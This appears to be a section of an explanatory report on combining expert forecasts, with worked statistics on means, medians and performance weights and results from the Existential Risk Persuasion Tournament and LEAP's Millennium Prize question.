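The squared error of the experts' average judgement equals their mean squared error minus the variance of their judgements. If three experts forecast 10, 20 and 60 and the correct answer is 20, their mean squared error is about 567 and the variance is about 467. Their average forecast is 30, so its squared error is 100, which is the difference between the two.

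By this identity, the average's squared error is never larger than the experts' mean squared error. It can still be larger than the best expert's, as it is in this example, where one expert was exactly right. More disagreement can also make the average less accurate. If the third expert had said 90, the spread would have risen to 1,267, but the experts' mean squared error would have risen by more, to 1,667, and the average would have been 20 points off instead of 10.

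Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. In nearly 10,000 forecasting experiments based on a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia database, *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that the crowd's forecast beat those of all its members less than 2% of the time. In the more than 10,000 contests analysed in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), two ways of pooling forecasts each had a mean relative error of about 20%, compared with 15% for the winners and 31% for a standard statistical method. But nobody knows the winner until the result is in, so the pooled forecast may still be the best available in advance.

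### Pooling without a shared construct

The mathematics of pooling does not require experts to think alike. One forecaster may estimate the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack from past attacks, and another from what current models can do. Even if their forecasts correlate weakly across questions, their errors can partly cancel as long as both are forecasting the same defined event. Their disagreement is useful if each method catches something the other misses.

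The argument for pooling fails when experts answer different questions. Suppose half a panel takes "an AI catastrophe" to mean at least a thousand deaths and the other half at least a million. If the correct probabilities are 40% and 5%, and every expert gives the correct one for their definition, the mean is 22.5%, which is wrong for both events. Recruiting more experts would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland warns that a poorly defined question may produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

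For severity ratings, we can calculate only one part of the identity, the spread. The other two parts require knowing the true answer, which we don't. So we can't tell whether the experts disagree because they make errors that cancel when their ratings are pooled, or because they are rating different things.

### Mean, median, performance weights and mixtures

The mean uses every judgement, but one extreme answer can move it a long way. The median is less affected by extreme answers but can be unstable when a panel is split into two groups. If six experts put a risk at 1% and four put it at 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 12.6%. If two of the six switch to 30%, the median rises to 30%, while the mean rises only to 18.4%.

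Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared the mean and the median using a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They pooled the first 30 forecasts on each question, and the median generally did better. In the V-Dem simulations described earlier, the median generally did worse. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the simulations used a short rating scale, which limits how extreme an answer can be.

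Neither the mean nor the median accounts for how much evidence the experts share. Suppose five people start at 50% and each moves to 70% after seeing some evidence. If they all saw the same report, 70% is the right pooled forecast. If each had independent evidence, their combined odds are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The mean and median are 70% in both cases.

Performance weights give more influence to experts with better records. The best-known version is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis. Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a set of "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The analyst compares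 these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, over *N* questions:

$$2N\sum_b s_b \ln\frac{s_b}{p_b}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. On ten seed questions, an expert with five true values in each middle range scores 0.55. An overconfident expert, with three true values below the 5th percentile, two in each middle range and three above the 95th, scores about 0.002. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

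Past accuracy helps to select forecasters in some settings. In Karvetski and colleagues' study, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, and pooling only those with the best records produced some of the clearest gains. The 0.70 is probably inflated, because the measure multiplied accuracy by the share of questions each person answered, and some people consistently answer more questions. For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding seed questions on which good performance predicts good judgement about rare, long-term harms.

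When experts disagree about a quantity such as economic growth, analysts can combine their probability distributions into a mixture and publish the whole curve. If half the panel expects growth of about 2% and the other half about 15%, the curve has a peak for each camp, and readers can see that hardly anyone expects the mean of 8.5%.

For a yes-or-no event, a mixture reduces to a single weighted mean, so analysts have to publish each camp's forecast as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 20% for the concerned camp and 0.12% for the other. A reader who trusts both camps equally would get about 10%, while one who gives the concerned camp a weight of one tenth would get about 2%.

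### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament that preceded this collaboration lets researchers check some of the experts' disagreements against outcomes. It brought together superforecasters and specialists in various risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

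In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published accuracy results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

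Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
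| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were wrong in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts could not have cancelled the error. Any weighted average would still fall between 9.7% and 24.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts expected faster technological progress in both areas, so they were closer on AI and further off on hydrogen, which may partly explain the groups' similar overall scores.

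In the tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. However, there was only weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, and they didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured those two methods.

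The results provide little evidence about whose long-term forecasts to trust. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A weighted mean differs from a simple mean only if the weights correlate with the forecasts, so weighting participants by short-run accuracy would probably have changed the pooled risk estimates very little.

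The four AI results also provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because the same advances in language models affected all of them. Four questions whose errors correlate at 0.7 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated experts.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts, provides a more recent test. In August and September 2025, it asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a probability of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Opinions varied widely. Murphy and colleagues note that a quarter of experts gave a probability above 81%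 for 2040, and another quarter gave one below 30%.

About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down. The system used 10,000 AI agents, and a formal check in the programming language Lean verified the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems by December.

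LEAP's question has stricter rules, which require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found the solution or gave substantial help. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem "has apparently been settled" but described its evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". The institute requires at least two years between publication and recognition, so if LEAP waits for that recognition, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

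Mayland gave a probability of only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other forecasters may have ignored the rule and estimated when AI would find a proof. Forecasters who gave low probabilities also tended to interpret "substantially assist" more strictly. The panel's median of 10% for 2027 may therefore combine forecasts of when AI will find a proof with forecasts of an institution's timetable.

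Even if we count the 60% forecast as correct, one outcome is very little evidence about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts. Even with 92 independent forecasts of 60%, the 95% interval for the share that came true would be about ±10 percentage points. The solution modestly favours the experts who gave higher probabilities. Someone who had trusted an 81% forecaster and a 30% forecaster equally should now favour the first by odds of 2.7 to 1.

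The early date is more informative about how much AI progress the panel expected. If the 2027 question were about when AI would find a proof, the median forecast would have given a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. Well-calibrated forecasters should see one in ten such events occur, so this could be bad luck. But the tournament's participants had also underestimated AI in mathematics, which makes a shared error more plausible. For 2030, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had medians of 20.4% and 20.5%, but this close agreement did not show whether either group was right.

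### How forecasters rated one another's reasons

When there is no track record to consult, people often judge forecasts by the reasons behind them. Karvetski and colleagues tested this with data from the last season of the geopolitical tournament. Forecasters used a checklist of good forecasting practices to rate the usefulness of other people's written explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The analysis covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations.

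Individual raters agreed only modestly. Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same explanations, the average correlation was 0.33 and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.24. But each explanation had about 11 ratings. If 0.33 is typical of all pairs of raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of those ratings a reliability of about 0.85, which is good by most guidelines.

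The average rating nevertheless correlated at only 0.07 with accuracy, measured relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. Chance limits any such correlation, because an event with a true probability of 10% will sometimes happen and make a good forecast look bad. But chance can't explain all of the weakness, because another score correlated with accuracy at 0.23 on the same explanations. To produce that score, Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score each explanation for 60 reasoning patterns, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias, and combined the results using weights based on earlier seasons.

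The raters favoured long explanations. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating but at −0.03 with accuracy. Raters also gave too little weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast when all the patterns were analysed together. They tended to reward patterns associated with accuracy, such as concrete reasoning, and to penalise those associated with errors, but they mainly misjudged how much weight to give each one. Because many raters made the same mistake, averaging their ratings preserved it.

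Ratings did better in a separate experiment with different forecasters and questions. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, their average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the language model's 0.16. The model was better at identifying accurate forecasters over many questions, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.33 for the human ratings. Organisers who want to weight experts by the quality of their arguments should therefore first test their rating method on questions with known answers, even if the raters agree.
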